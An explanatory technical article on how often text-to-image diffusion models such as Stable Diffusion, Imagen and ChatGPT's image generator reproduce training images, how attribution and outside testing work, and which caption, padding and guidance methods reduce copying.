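A model that draws a prism for "The Dark Side of the Moon" has learned something useful to people who study culture. Cetinic (2022), in *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models*, argues that efforts to prevent copying can destroy such knowledge. OpenAI had removed repeated images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2 to stop the model from reproducing them. Famous works appear many times because they are famous, so removing the repetitions weakens the link between a title and its picture.

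Cetinic compared DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion on six prompts, including "Starry night", "The garden of earthly delights" and "Magical mystery tour". Stable Diffusion's pictures kept the cultural references, while DALL-E 2's were more literal. Stable Diffusion was also the only one to keep the association in the prompt for the psychologist Carl Jung sailing on Lake Zurich, which described a new scene rather than a known picture.

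Cetinic also doubts that a neutral model is possible, because a company's choices about what to filter reflect its own culture. Given the prompt "Songs of faith and devotion", the title of a Depeche Mode album, Stable Diffusion mostly drew Christian images and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 mostly Eastern ones. Cetinic suspects that OpenAI had tried to reduce a Western bias and replaced it with another bias.

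Six prompts can't show that removing duplicates caused the difference, since the two models also had different designs and training data. Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers removed duplicates, yet the model produced recognizable versions of 183 still works from their titles. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic note that posters, mugs and bags showing *The Starry Night* remain in LAION's collection after near-duplicates are removed, and these can preserve the link between the title and the image. Removing duplicates may therefore weaken a model's cultural knowledge, but it doesn't erase it.

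One argument for limiting what models draw is that unauthorized images of protected material can harm rights holders, as Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*. Most of them work for Sony's AI research group, and Sony owns film, music and game rights. They distinguish users who deliberately ask for protected material from those who get it without meaning to. The second case could happen with a title, for example if a teacher types "the dark side of the moon" for an astronomy lesson and gets a version of an album cover without knowing it.

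Refusing prompts that contain certain names only partly solves the problem. Hoag and colleagues tested 14 models on characters, celebrities and logos, but not on artworks. On average, 27% to 28% of the prompts that described a subject without naming it still produced a recognizable version. Refusing a title like "The Kiss" would also block many harmless requests.

A developer could instead let the model keep what it has learned and control what users receive. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) defend this approach for unwanted training data in general in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They prefer a model that was trained on someone's data but has a statistical guarantee against revealing it to one that was not trained on the data but might still reveal the same information. They note that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content without explicit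 training on it, so removing a work from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing it.

For a named artwork, this could mean allowing a new picture that evokes the work but blocking a near-copy. The system would need to tell the two apart, and human raters and software agree least about partial reuse. The model would also have to produce a new version, which many don't do reliably when the work is well known. Among still works that the models reproduced recognizably more than 80% of the time, average reuse was 0.34 to 0.42 for Imagen 4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but 0.15 for Flux Schnell.

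The right response also depends on the work. Somepalli and colleagues say that replication may be acceptable or even desirable in some situations and "stealing" in others. A student who asks for *The Starry Night* probably wants Van Gogh's composition, which is long out of copyright. The cover of *The Dark Side of the Moon* is much more recent, and a close copy could compete with licensed posters. Models reproduce the old works most reliably when prompted with their titles, so a rule against all copying would block many pictures that anyone may already reproduce.

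## How often reproduction happens, and what is known about current systems

In 2023, two teams published figures on how often Stable Diffusion copies its training images. One team used prompts chosen because they were likely to cause copying and found a rate of about 0.03%. The other used prompts from ordinary users and found a rate of 1.2%. The first rate is lower, despite the choice of prompts, because the teams counted different things.

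### Captions of heavily repeated images

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether large models reproduce individual images at all, so they focused on the most likely cases. They compared the CLIP embeddings of 160 million of Stable Diffusion's training images, picked the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates, and used their captions as prompts. They generated 500 images per caption, or 175 million in total.

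After flagging the captions that produced the same picture with many seeds, the team identified 94 training images by pixel distance and 13 more by eye, for a total of 107. That is one recovered image per about 3,300 captions.

Dividing 107 by 175 million gives 0.6 in a million, which understates the chance that a single output is a copy, because each of the 107 images had to appear at least 10 times to be flagged. Together they account for at least 1,070 outputs, or 6 in a million. If each image had one caption that produced it with every seed, they would account for 53,500 outputs, or about 300 in a million.

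Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The team had searched only among repeated images, so this doesn't show that rarer ones are safe. Photographs of a recognizable person made up 58% of the recovered images, products for sale 17%, and logos or posters 14%. About a tenth were other art and graphics. The pixel test may partly explain why there was so little art, because websites often republish a press photograph unchanged, while reproductions of a painting differ in colour and cropping.

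Nasr and colleagues also tested the first version of Google's Imagen, which had two billion parameters. For both models, they tried unusual images too, meaning those whose CLIP embeddings were furthest from their 1,000 nearest neighbours:

| Model | Captions used as prompts | Training images recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000, from the most repeated images | 107 (0.03%) |
| Imagen | 1,000, from the most repeated images | 23 (2.3%) |
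| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000, from the most unusual images | 0 |
| Imagen | 500, from the most unusual images | 3 (0.6%) |

The first two rows aren't a fair comparison of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, because Imagen's 1,000 captions came from the top of the list, where copying is most likely. The paper describes Imagen's rate for repeated images as significantly higher, but if all 107 of Stable Diffusion's copies came from its own top 1,000, its rate there would be 10.7%.

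The results for unusual images are better evidence that Imagen memorized more. They also show that a large model can reproduce an image that appears only once in its training data, since all three images appeared only once. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

### Prompts from ordinary users

Somepalli and colleagues measured copying in ordinary use with 100,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had given Stable Diffusion. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared each output with about 400 million training images. About 1,200 outputs (1.2%) had an SSCD similarity score above 0.5 with at least one training image.

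In some of these cases the prompt named what the picture showed, such as the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. In others the prompt had little to do with the matching caption, so the user had no reason to suspect a copy. For example, one user asked for a "flower made of fire" on a black background, and the output matched a picture captioned "Colorful Cattleya Orchids (2020) by JessicaJenney".

With so many prompts, sampling error is less than 0.1 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how many of the 1,200 outputs are copies, because some high scores came only from simple textures.

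Searching more images also produces more accidental matches. If each unrelated training image had a one-in-100-billion chance of scoring above 0.5 against a given output, a search of 400 million images would find a false match for about 0.4% of outputs, which is a third of the measured rate. A search of 12 million images, like the one in the 2022 study, would find one for only 0.012%.

Somepalli and colleagues nevertheless think that 1.2% is probably an underestimate, because SSCD is unlikely to find every match. The search also covered only 400 million images, about 40% of the dataset. If every copied image occurred just once and all the matches were real, searching the whole dataset would raise the rate to about 3%. The increase would probably be smaller, because copied images often have duplicates, so a search of 40% of the data would usually find one.

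The 2022 study used training captions as prompts, and between 0.5% and 2% of its outputs copied at least one object. Somepalli and colleagues write that using such captions increases copying, but the rate in the second test, which used users' prompts, falls within the same range. That test also used a different model and searched far more images, so the similar rates don't show that captions make no difference.

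### Why the two rates can't be compared

The 0.03% is the share of captions that produced a near-copy of a whole image, as confirmed by the team. The 1.2% is the share of outputs that scored above a loose threshold. An output with a copied sofa in a new room could count towards the 1.2% but not the 0.03%.

The number of seeds matters too. A caption that produces a copy for 10 seeds in 500 could pass Nasr and colleagues' test, but a single output from that caption has only a 2% chance of being a copy. The models also differ, because Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers had removed many duplicates from its training data. To find out how much the prompts matter, researchers would have to run both sets of prompts through one model, with the same number of seeds and the same measure.

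Stable Diffusion has no single copying rate, because the rate varies greatly with how the prompts are chosen. Webster published 500 prompts for version 1.4, selected for signs of copying, and 345 of them led to a copied image or template. The 1.2% rate is closest to what users experienced, but it describes early users' prompts and a model from 2022.

### Removing images from the training data

All of these tests look for a training image that resembles the output. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) instead examines whether an output would change if a particular image had been missing from training. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model once for every image left out, which takes far too much computation for large datasets.

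They avoided this by building each generator from several smaller diffusion models, which they trained on different parts of the data. At every denoising step, the software averages the components' predictions. To remove an image, the software switches off every component trained on it.

Suppose there are four components and each image goes to two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the system can handle up to six images with a different pair for each. To remove the image that went to components 1 and 2, the software switches off both. An image that went to components 1 and 3 still has influence through component 3. Since no two images go to the same pair, removing one never completely removes another. With 20 components and 10 per image, there are 184,756 combinations, more than enough for the 162,770 images in the largest training set that Dai and Gifford used.

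The software then generates the image again with the same prompt and the same random noise. If *y* is the original output, *y*ᵢ is the output without item *i*, and *d* is a measure of distance, then

counterfactual radius = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

The radius is the largest change that removing any one item can cause. In most of the experiments, an item was a single image. In others it was all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist.

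Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on 256 to 162,770 images of digits, clothes, faces, art and everyday objects. The average radius shrank as the number of images grew, whether they measured distance in pixels or with CLIP. They call this "attribution decay".

In one of their examples, the training set had 1,336 artworks, and the closest match to the output was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's works changed the output considerably. In another example, with 50,000 artworks, the closest match was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the output almost the same. Resemblance to a training image therefore became a less reliable sign of influence as the dataset grew.

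Dai and Gifford tested whether the radius shrinks only because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, rather than one image. The radius still shrank when the set grew from 256 images to 8,192. It also shrank when every image appeared equally often in training, and when the generators took text prompts.

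The design of these generators could also weaken copying, because only some of the components have seen any given image, and the other components' predictions dilute what those have memorized. To address this concern, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, nearly all with one image left out, and again found that the radius shrank. But these models were trained on only 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits. Even the largest set in the main experiments was thousands of times smaller than the billions of images used to train some commercial models.

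### How an output can be both a copy and untraceable

Dai and Gifford acknowledge that a model trained on about a billion images can still produce near-copies. They put the rate at about one in a million. That figure appears to be the number of recovered images divided by the number of outputs, so the share of outputs that are copies would be higher. Their own experiments would almost certainly miss such rare events, because they calculated most averages from only 25 to 100 outputs. At one copy per million outputs, a sample of 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a copy.

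An output can also be an obvious copy and still have a small radius. In the earlier example of a caption shared by 1,000 copies of a poster and 10 other images, the poster has a weight of 99.010% in the ideal denoiser's first prediction. Removing one copy would reduce that weight to 99.009%. The output would be practically the same, so nobody could attribute it to any one of the 1,000 files. Removing all 1,000 copies would reduce the weight to zero.

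Removing everything by one artist would also remove many of these copies, but not those that the dataset lists under another name. When Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, raised the case of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*, Dai replied that a model trained without any of Hockney's works might still produce something like it if parodies or other traces of the painting remained in the data. Weak traceability for a famous picture can therefore result from how often people have copied it.

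Gizmodo, a technology site, reported that even if an output looks exactly like an artist's work, removing that work from the training data will not change the output. That may be true of a picture with many copies in the data, but it is unlikely for the three images that Imagen reproduced after training on a single copy of each.

Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because large datasets contain the same features many times. If so, removing duplicates could make copying rarer and the remaining outputs easier to trace.

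Their result also concerns one image, person or artist at a time, and removing larger groups can change an output greatly. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that removing the images its method picked as influential visibly changed the composition, style or content of outputs, while removing random images made almost no difference. *GUDA* (2026) estimates which group of training images matters most to an output. Its estimates agreed with retraining 72.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a method based on CLIP similarity and 10% for chance.

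In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann says that reliable attribution would show whether a resemblance comes from copying or coincidence. He expects that attribution will fail for the models that matter and that courts will therefore need other methods. For near-copies, the resemblance itself is often enough to show copying, because hundreds of matching details are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Attribution would help most with looser resemblances, but it seems to work worst on them.

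### Real signatures on ChatGPT's cartoons

The evidence on current commercial systems is less systematic. In October 2026, Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, reported that ChatGPT was adding real cartoonists' signatures to cartoons in the style of *The New Yorker*. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes the reporter, Andrew Deck, who documented this for more than 15 of the magazine's cartoonists. Deck found dozens of examples in online forums, with the signatures of Harry Bliss, Emily Flake and others. In his own tests, ChatGPT also produced the signatures of George Booth, Liza Donnelly, Ellis Rosen and Saul Steinberg.

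According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026), one cartoon that had already spread widely showed the singer Dolly Parton and the actor Tim Curry, who had both died that August, entering heaven arm in arm. A fan had asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook. It carried the signature "BLOPER", which the cartoonist Brendan Loper uses, and strangers wrote to Loper to ask whether it was real.

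OpenAI declined to explain how its models had learned the signatures. After Nieman Lab contacted the company, ChatGPT began to show a warning when users asked for New Yorker-style cartoons. The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* quotes "This prompt may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content" as OpenAI's reply to Nieman Lab, but the words read like the warning that TechSpot describes. When the investigation was published, ChatGPT was still putting real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons.

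Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. A spokesperson for the magazine said that it had never allowed any developer of language models to train on its cartoons. The cartoons could have entered the training data through blogs and social media accounts, which often repost them without a licence.

A copied signature isn't evidence that the whole cartoon was copied. Nobody had a reason to draw the scene in the Parton cartoon before the two deaths, so the cartoon as a whole is very unlikely to be a near-copy of an older one. But an artist's signature stays nearly the same across hundreds of drawings while everything else changes, so copying it resembles template reproduction, with the signature as the fixed part. If the handwriting closely matches the original, the output reproduces a distinctive part of the training images, even if the drawing is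 new.

The letters in a signature are weaker evidence than the shape of the handwriting, which is harder to learn from text. A chat model could have learned from text that Loper draws for *The New Yorker* and signs as "BLOPER", and included the name in its instructions to the image generator. The Daily Cartoonist shows a generated Pat Byrnes signature above a real one, so readers can compare the handwriting. A stronger test would measure how closely many generated signatures match real ones, and how much the match varies between seeds.

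The list of 15 cartoonists also doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's cartoons have a real signature, because people post the most striking results in forums. It does show that the problem affects more than one artist. A style can also be enough to reproduce something specific, since the user who asked for the Parton cartoon didn't name Loper.

### What outsiders can infer about closed systems

The team that tested Imagen in 2023 included several Google researchers and could compare the model's outputs with its training images. Most people who test a commercial system can't see the training captions or images, so they have to guess which prompts might produce a copy and search the web for matches. A near-copy of a published picture is still good evidence of memorization, unless the chat system found the picture through a web search or the user uploaded it. Failing to find a match proves little,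 because the original may no longer be online.

Checking whether different seeds give the same picture avoids this problem but requires a fixed prompt. In a chat system, a language model may rewrite the user's request before it reaches the image generator. If the wording changes each time, a memorized picture may appear only occasionally, and the test will miss it. If the rewritten prompt is long and detailed, the outputs may look alike even though none is a copy.

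Rewriting a prompt can also change how often a system copies training images. Adding Klimt's name to a request for "The Kiss" would make his painting more likely to appear, while replacing the title with a description of a couple in golden robes would probably make it less likely. A low copying rate in a chat system could therefore come from the rewriting rather than from the image generator.

Output filters add another unknown. If a share *c* of a model's outputs are copies and a filter blocks a share *f* of those copies, the share that users see is

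visible rate = c(1 − f) / (1 − cf)

If 2% of a model's outputs are copies and a filter catches 90% of them, about 0.2% of the images users receive are copies. Users would see the same rate from an unfiltered model that copies a tenth as often. But if someone bypassed the filter or the model's parameters leaked, the first model would give people copies ten times as often as the second.

Filters can also change from one day to the next, so a test may be out of date as soon as it is published. ChatGPT's new warning applied to requests for New Yorker-style cartoons, but the signatures kept appearing on other cartoons. OpenAI may have restricted some prompts without changing what the model had learned, which would explain this, but outsiders can't confirm it.

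Results from older models don't show whether newer ones copy more or less. Nasr and colleagues trained small models on CIFAR-10 and tested what share of the training images they could identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of other images. That share rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the quality of the generated images improved during training. They warn that stronger models may therefore reveal more about their training data. But the models had also seen each image more often by then, which could also explain the rise.

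Identifying a training image is also much easier than making a model reproduce it. Nasr and colleagues generated about a million images with 16 such models and recovered only 2.5% of the dataset.

Larger datasets and the removal of duplicates should reduce copying, while larger networks and longer training should increase it. In public tests, three newer generators copied product templates less than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did, but Imagen 4 produced recognizable versions of a larger number of famous still images than older models did.

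A developer could provide much better evidence without publishing its training data. It could run a fixed set of users' prompts and training captions through the image generator, with prompt rewriting and filters switched off, and search its training images for matches to the outputs. Repeating the test on the finished product would show how much of the protection against reproduction comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

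## Changing training captions and generation to reduce copying

A developer whose model copies training images can change the training data, the prompt embeddings or the way the software generates images. Changing the data affects what the model learns but requires new training. The other two methods work on a trained model without changing its parameters.

### Removing duplicates from the training data

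Deduplication software looks for groups of nearly identical images and keeps one from each. How much this helps depends partly on the captions. In the earlier example of 1,000 copies of a poster that share a caption with 10 other images, keeping one copy cuts the poster's weight from 99% to 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the caption belongs to the poster alone, the weight is 100% before and after. Removing the copies then helps only because the network trains on the poster a thousand times less often and has less opportunity to memorize it.

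Stable Diffusion 2 is the best-known test of deduplication. After its developers removed many duplicates from the training data, whole-image copies became rare among the prompts Webster collected, but copied templates remained nearly as common as before. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) found that 96 of Webster's prompts still led version 2.0 to produce copied templates with SSCD scores above 0.7. Deduplication may not account for all of the improvement, because the software also pads prompts differently in version 2.

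A looser search for duplicates would catch more templates but would also delete pictures that only look alike. Somepalli and colleagues therefore suggest keeping many near-duplicates and giving them new captions, so that a false match does little harm. They also suggest checking some groups by hand, since it may be acceptable for a model to copy famous paintings. Removing every extra copy of such a painting would weaken the model's association between the painting and its title.

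They also suggest leaving very simple images out of the training data. In their experiments, outputs that matched simpler training images tended to have higher SSCD scores (a correlation of about −0.3 between complexity and score). But simple textures can produce high scores by accident, so part of this correlation may come from the measure rather than from copying.

### Training with several captions per image

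To test changes to captions, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 image-caption pairs from LAION. In the most effective version, the captioning model BLIP wrote 20 captions for each image, and the software picked one of these or the original at random each time the image came up. The table gives the SSCD score that the top 5% of outputs exceeded, for a training set without repetition and for one in which some images came up five times as often, always with the same caption unless the remedy changed it:

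| Change during training | No repeated images | Some repeated images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| 20 extra captions per image | 0.420 | 0.470 |
| Noise added to the caption's embeddings | 0.560 | 0.598 |
| Some captions replaced with random words | 0.565 | 0.580 |
| A word of the caption repeated | 0.614 | 0.644 |
| Random words added or substituted | 0.638 | 0.669 |

Small changes to the wording hardly helped. In the earlier experiment, repeating some images with 20 captions each seemed to reduce copying, but the other images kept a single caption. When every image had 21 captions (second row), repetition raised the score from 0.420 to 0.470. Varied captions therefore reduce copying, but repeating an image still increases it.

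Part of the benefit probably comes from pairing each image with the same caption less often, because without repetition an image appeared fewer than eight times with any one of its 21 captions. The original caption was drawn about 5% of the time, the same share as in DALL-E 3's training. A model trained this way would have fewer chances to learn what a painting's title refers to.

Somepalli and colleagues report that the changes had little effect on image quality or on how well images matched their prompts. In their separate experiment on repetition, however, varied captions moderately worsened FID when images were repeated very often.

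They also tried adding or substituting random words in the prompt after training. This lowered the score for the model trained with repeated images from 0.663 to 0.555, although the same change had been useless during training. This is probably because a network trained with random words learns to ignore them, while unexpected words in a prompt make it less like the memorized caption.

### Adding objects and positions to captions

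*Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPTA, a method that varies captions according to what each image contains. RAPTA uses an object detector to find objects in a training image and assigns each one to a cell of a three-by-three grid. It then adds this information to the caption, as in "with a dog in the top-left" or "featuring a dog and a chair".

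CLIP scores how well each version matches the image, and the software draws one version at random each time it uses the image. If version *v* has the similarity *S*ᵥ, its probability is

p(v) = Sᵥ^γ / Σᵤ Sᵤ^γ

where the sum runs over all versions, including the original caption, and negative similarities count as zero. With two versions that score 0.30 and 0.20, a *γ* of 1 gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. A *γ* of 2 gives 69% and 31%, so a higher *γ* favours captions that fit the image well.

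The model trained with RAPTA had a copy rate of 2.6%, compared with 3.2% to 7.4% for three other models. Its FID of 8.1 was similar to the best FID among the other three. But its images matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 23.1 compared with 27.8 to 33.2, even though RAPTA selects captions that fit their images.

This is weak evidence that the captions reduced copying, because other differences between the models could also have affected the rates. The team identified copies with a detector they built themselves. They set its threshold using about 1,200 pairs of images, of which only about 25 were near-duplicates and about 200 were alike in style, so the copy rate includes images that share only a style.

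RAPTA also keeps the whole original caption in every version, so Klimt's portrait would always appear with its title. The *EnTruth* experiment suggests that this might weaken the painting's link to one exact caption but not to its title. BLIP's captions are less likely to have this problem because they mostly describe what an image shows.

### Changing the padding

Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts with repeated end tokens, and Kim and No tested two ways to reduce the influence of this padding. The first pads the prompt with "!" instead and replaces the end token's embedding with zeros. The second keeps the usual padding but replaces 70% of its embeddings with zeros, starting next to the end token. Replacing all the padding embeddings often ruined the image.

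The table shows the results for 458 prompts that reliably produce a copy. SSCD compares each image with the unmodified output, the CLIP score measures how well the image matches the prompt, and the aesthetic score predicts how people would rate its appearance:

| Change | SSCD | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad with "!" | 0.14 | 0.32 | 5.21 |
| Pad with "!" and zero the end token | 0.08 | 0.31 | 5.09 |
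| Zero 70% of the padding | 0.10 | 0.31 | 5.13 |
| Add random words to the prompt | 0.58 | 0.31 | 5.23 |

Different seeds also gave different pictures again. The changes add almost no computation and had little effect on scores for 1,500 ordinary prompts. Padding with "!" and zeroing the end token lowered the average CLIP score from 0.35 to 0.34 and the average aesthetic score from 5.47 to 5.42.

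On Webster's 500 prompts, the average SSCD score was still 0.39 after the same change, much higher than the 0.08 in the main test. Kim and No note that many of these prompts don't reliably produce copies. Many others produce templates, which seem to depend more on the words of the prompt than on the padding.

The 0.39 average also depends on the choice of comparison image. If a prompt never led to a copy, changing its padding may barely alter the picture, so the new image will score highly against the unmodified output even though neither is a copy. The average therefore doesn't measure how much copying remained.

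### Steering away from the usual prediction

Zhao and colleagues change the guidance formula instead. Their method, GUARD, adds a third prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance normally combines:

guided prediction = ε̂(empty) + s · [ε̂(weakened) − ε̂(empty)] − r · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty)]

The last term pushes the image away from what the prompt would normally produce. The middle term pulls it towards the prediction for the same prompt with less attention to certain tokens. Without this pull, a strong push can make the image incoherent or unrelated to the prompt.

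In an earlier example of guidance, the prediction at one point was 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.12 with the real one, and a guidance strength of 7.5 gave 0.25. If the weakened prompt gives 0.11, *s* is 7.5 and *r* is 1, GUARD gives

0.10 + 7.5 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.155

To choose which tokens to weaken, the software finds the highest attention weight *M*ᵢ that each token receives from any region of the image. It then calculates how far this is above the average for the prompt:

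Zᵢ = (Mᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

At every denoising step, the software checks whether *Z*ᵢ is above a threshold and, if so, scales down the token's attention scores before the softmax. Zhao and colleagues call the method surgical and give a threshold of 3 as an example. For whole-image copies, however, they tried only thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, which select even tokens with only slightly more attention than average.

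They tested GUARD on prompts whose unmodified outputs had SSCD scores above 0.7, because including milder cases makes any remedy look better. The table shows the results with the settings that reduced copying most, among those that kept CLIP scores within a set limit:

| Prompts | SSCD: unmodified | SSCD: GUARD | CLIP score: unmodified | CLIP score: GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, whole-image copies (72) | 0.875 | 0.079 | 0.346 | 0.266 |
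| Version 1.4, templates (143) | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.219 | 0.186 |
| Version 2.0, templates (96) | 0.735 | 0.193 | 0.215 | 0.183 |

Template copying in version 1.4 was the hardest to prevent. A method that adjusts the starting noise did slightly better on it, averaging 0.479. Zhao and colleagues found that the end token stands out when the model copies a whole image but not when it copies a template, which helps explain why remedies aimed at that token work poorly for templates.

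The fall in CLIP scores for whole-image copies is larger than the real loss of prompt fidelity, because a copied training image often fits its caption unusually well. Ordinary training captions scored only 0.299 in the same model. With settings chosen for prompt fidelity, GUARD also reached 0.299, with an SSCD score of 0.206. For templates, settings chosen the same way gave SSCD scores of 0.667 in version 1.4 and 0.558 in version 2.0, so most of the reduction in copying was lost in version 1.4.

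Zhao and colleagues chose the settings separately for each group of prompts, apparently using the same prompts they tested on. A service that had to use one setting for every request would probably get worse results. GUARD also increased the time per image in version 1.4 from 7.6 to 11 seconds. Weakening attention without the repulsion term took 7.8 seconds and reduced the SSCD score for whole-image copies to 0.109, so it may be the better choice where speed matters.

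### Spreading attention and strengthening the words

Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, take a different approach, in which the words of the prompt receive more weight than usual. The software first spreads attention across neighbouring tokens, then doubles the weights of the prompt's words and cuts those of the padding to a tenth. If *A* contains the original attention weights, the new weights are

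Â = (1 − α) · A + α · B(A) · Λ

Here *B* does the spreading, and *Λ* multiplies each token's weight by 2 for words, 0.1 for padding, and 1 for the start token and the first end token. The number *α* sets the strength of the change and was 1 in the main tests. The spreading happens only in the first 5 of 50 denoising steps in version 1.4 and the first 10 in version 2.0, while the multiplication continues throughout.

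*B* spreads each token's attention along a bell curve whose width is *σ*. Suppose that a word in the middle of a long prompt has 50% of the attention and *σ* is 1. The table follows this share and ignores what the other tokens contribute:

| Position | Before | After spreading | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Each word next to it | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Each word two places away | 0% | 3% | 5% |

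The weight on the original word falls from 50% to 40%, although the total weight on the words doubles from 50% to 100%. (The new weights no longer have to add up to 100% across the prompt.) A multiplier above about 2.5 would give the word more than its original weight. At a *σ* of 4, the word would keep only 10% of its original weight after spreading and 20% after doubling.

Spreading attention across neighbouring tokens is useful if they carry some of the same information. In "Blue Guitar - Throw Pillow", the embedding for "Guitar" can also reflect "Blue", so moving attention between them does not necessarily lose the colour. Spreading weakens information that only one token carries. Joo and colleagues suggest that this is how the method weakens the link to a training image while keeping the subject.

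They generated ten images from each of 500 prompts with version 1.4 and 219 with version 2.0:

| Setting | Version 1.4: SSCD | Version 1.4: CLIP score | Version 2.0: SSCD | Version 2.0: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.544 | 0.301 | 0.295 | 0.264 |
| σ = 1 | 0.233 | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.258 |
| σ = 4 | 0.227 | 0.273 | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| σ = 10 | 0.184 | 0.259 | 0.164 | 0.220 |
| σ = 100 | 0.155 | 0.248 | 0.162 | 0.220 |

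Wider spreading reduced copying further but made images match their prompts less well. In version 1.4, Joo and colleagues compared their method with one that adjusts the starting noise. At the same SSCD score of 0.227, their method had a CLIP score of 0.273, compared with 0.265 for the other.

The results for version 2.0 are weaker. Raising *σ* from 1 to 4 lowered the SSCD score by only 0.044, while a model that predicts people's preferences rated the images much lower (−1.08 compared with −0.55). Nearly all the prompts for version 2.0 lead to templates, which SSCD can miss, so the version's low score without any remedy doesn't mean little copying occurred.

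Spreading attention may not be the main reason this approach reduces copying. In a test on 340 of the prompts, changing the weights of words and padding without any spreading reduced the SSCD score from 0.547 to 0.205. Adding spreading at a *σ* of 4 raised the SSCD score slightly to 0.209 but also raised the CLIP score from 0.260 to 0.269, so in this version it mainly improved the images. When the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 100%, however, spreading reduced the SSCD score from 0.383 to 0.331.

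### Why weaker and stronger prompts can both reduce copying

GUARD weakens parts of a prompt, while Joo and colleagues strengthen the prompt's words. Both approaches can reduce copying because a prompt affects both the direction and the size of the image's change at each step.

Suppose that the padding points towards one training image and the words carry more general information about the subject. The padding gets 70% of the attention, the words 20% and the start token 10%. Halving the influence of both padding and words leaves them with 35% and 10%, so the padding still has 3.5 times as much influence. The image will move towards the training image more slowly, but in much the same direction. With the multipliers that Joo and colleagues use, the padding's influence falls to 7% and the words' influence rises to 40%, which makes the model less likely to retrieve the training image.

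Joo and colleagues tested this by separating the direction of guidance from its strength at each step. They used a variant of their method that spreads attention only among the words and rescales the weights:

| Direction of guidance | Strength of guidance | SSCD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.547 |
| Original | Changed | 0.499 |
| Changed | Original | 0.343 |
| Changed | Changed | 0.346 |

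Changing only the direction had nearly the same effect as changing both. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found when they lowered the guidance strength to 1 without any other remedy. Copying decreased and the images got worse, but the average SSCD score was still 0.571.

Strengthening the whole prompt, as ordinary guidance does, makes a copy more likely if most of the attention is on the tokens that retrieve a training image. Joo and colleagues found that when they kept the spreading and the weaker padding, doubling the weight of the words made images match their prompts better with about the same amount of copying. For example, one image for "Blue Guitar - Throw Pillow" had a blue pillow with a brown guitar at normal weight, and the guitar became blue when the weights were doubled.

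The padding example fits whole-image copies better than templates. If the model associates the words "Area Rug by Andover Mills" with a particular room, doubling their weight could make that room more likely to appear. Spreading attention among those words may not help either, because they would all lead to the same template.

### How well the remedies transfer

Most of these tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2 and prompts already known to cause copying. Even within version 1.4, results for the same remedy can vary greatly. Wen and colleagues proposed adjusting a prompt's embeddings until the prompt has less effect on the denoiser's prediction. On whole-image copies, this left an average SSCD score of 0.51 in Kim and No's test but only 0.115 in the test by Zhao and colleagues, who searched for the best settings. Comparisons between remedies therefore depend heavily on how carefully researchers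 tuned each one.

A remedy could also harm ordinary images, so Joo and colleagues tried applying theirs only when a detector flagged a prompt. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught 58% of the 500 prompts from the copying test. The average SSCD score across all 500 prompts was 0.35, compared with 0.21 when they applied the remedy to every prompt.

On DeepFloyd IF, a model with a different text encoder, a milder setting chosen on Stable Diffusion reduced the number of images with a copied template from 56 to 29 out of 144, but it also lowered the predicted preference score from 0.40 to 0.11. Another setting had reduced copying slightly more on Stable Diffusion, but it left 54 images with a copied template on DeepFloyd IF.

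Zhao and colleagues applied Webster's prompts to Stable Diffusion 3, and only 39 of the 500 produced SSCD scores above even 0.3. For these 39, GUARD reduced the average score from 0.337 to 0.168. The number was low partly because researchers had selected the prompts for older models, so the test provides little evidence about images that only Stable Diffusion 3 has memorized.

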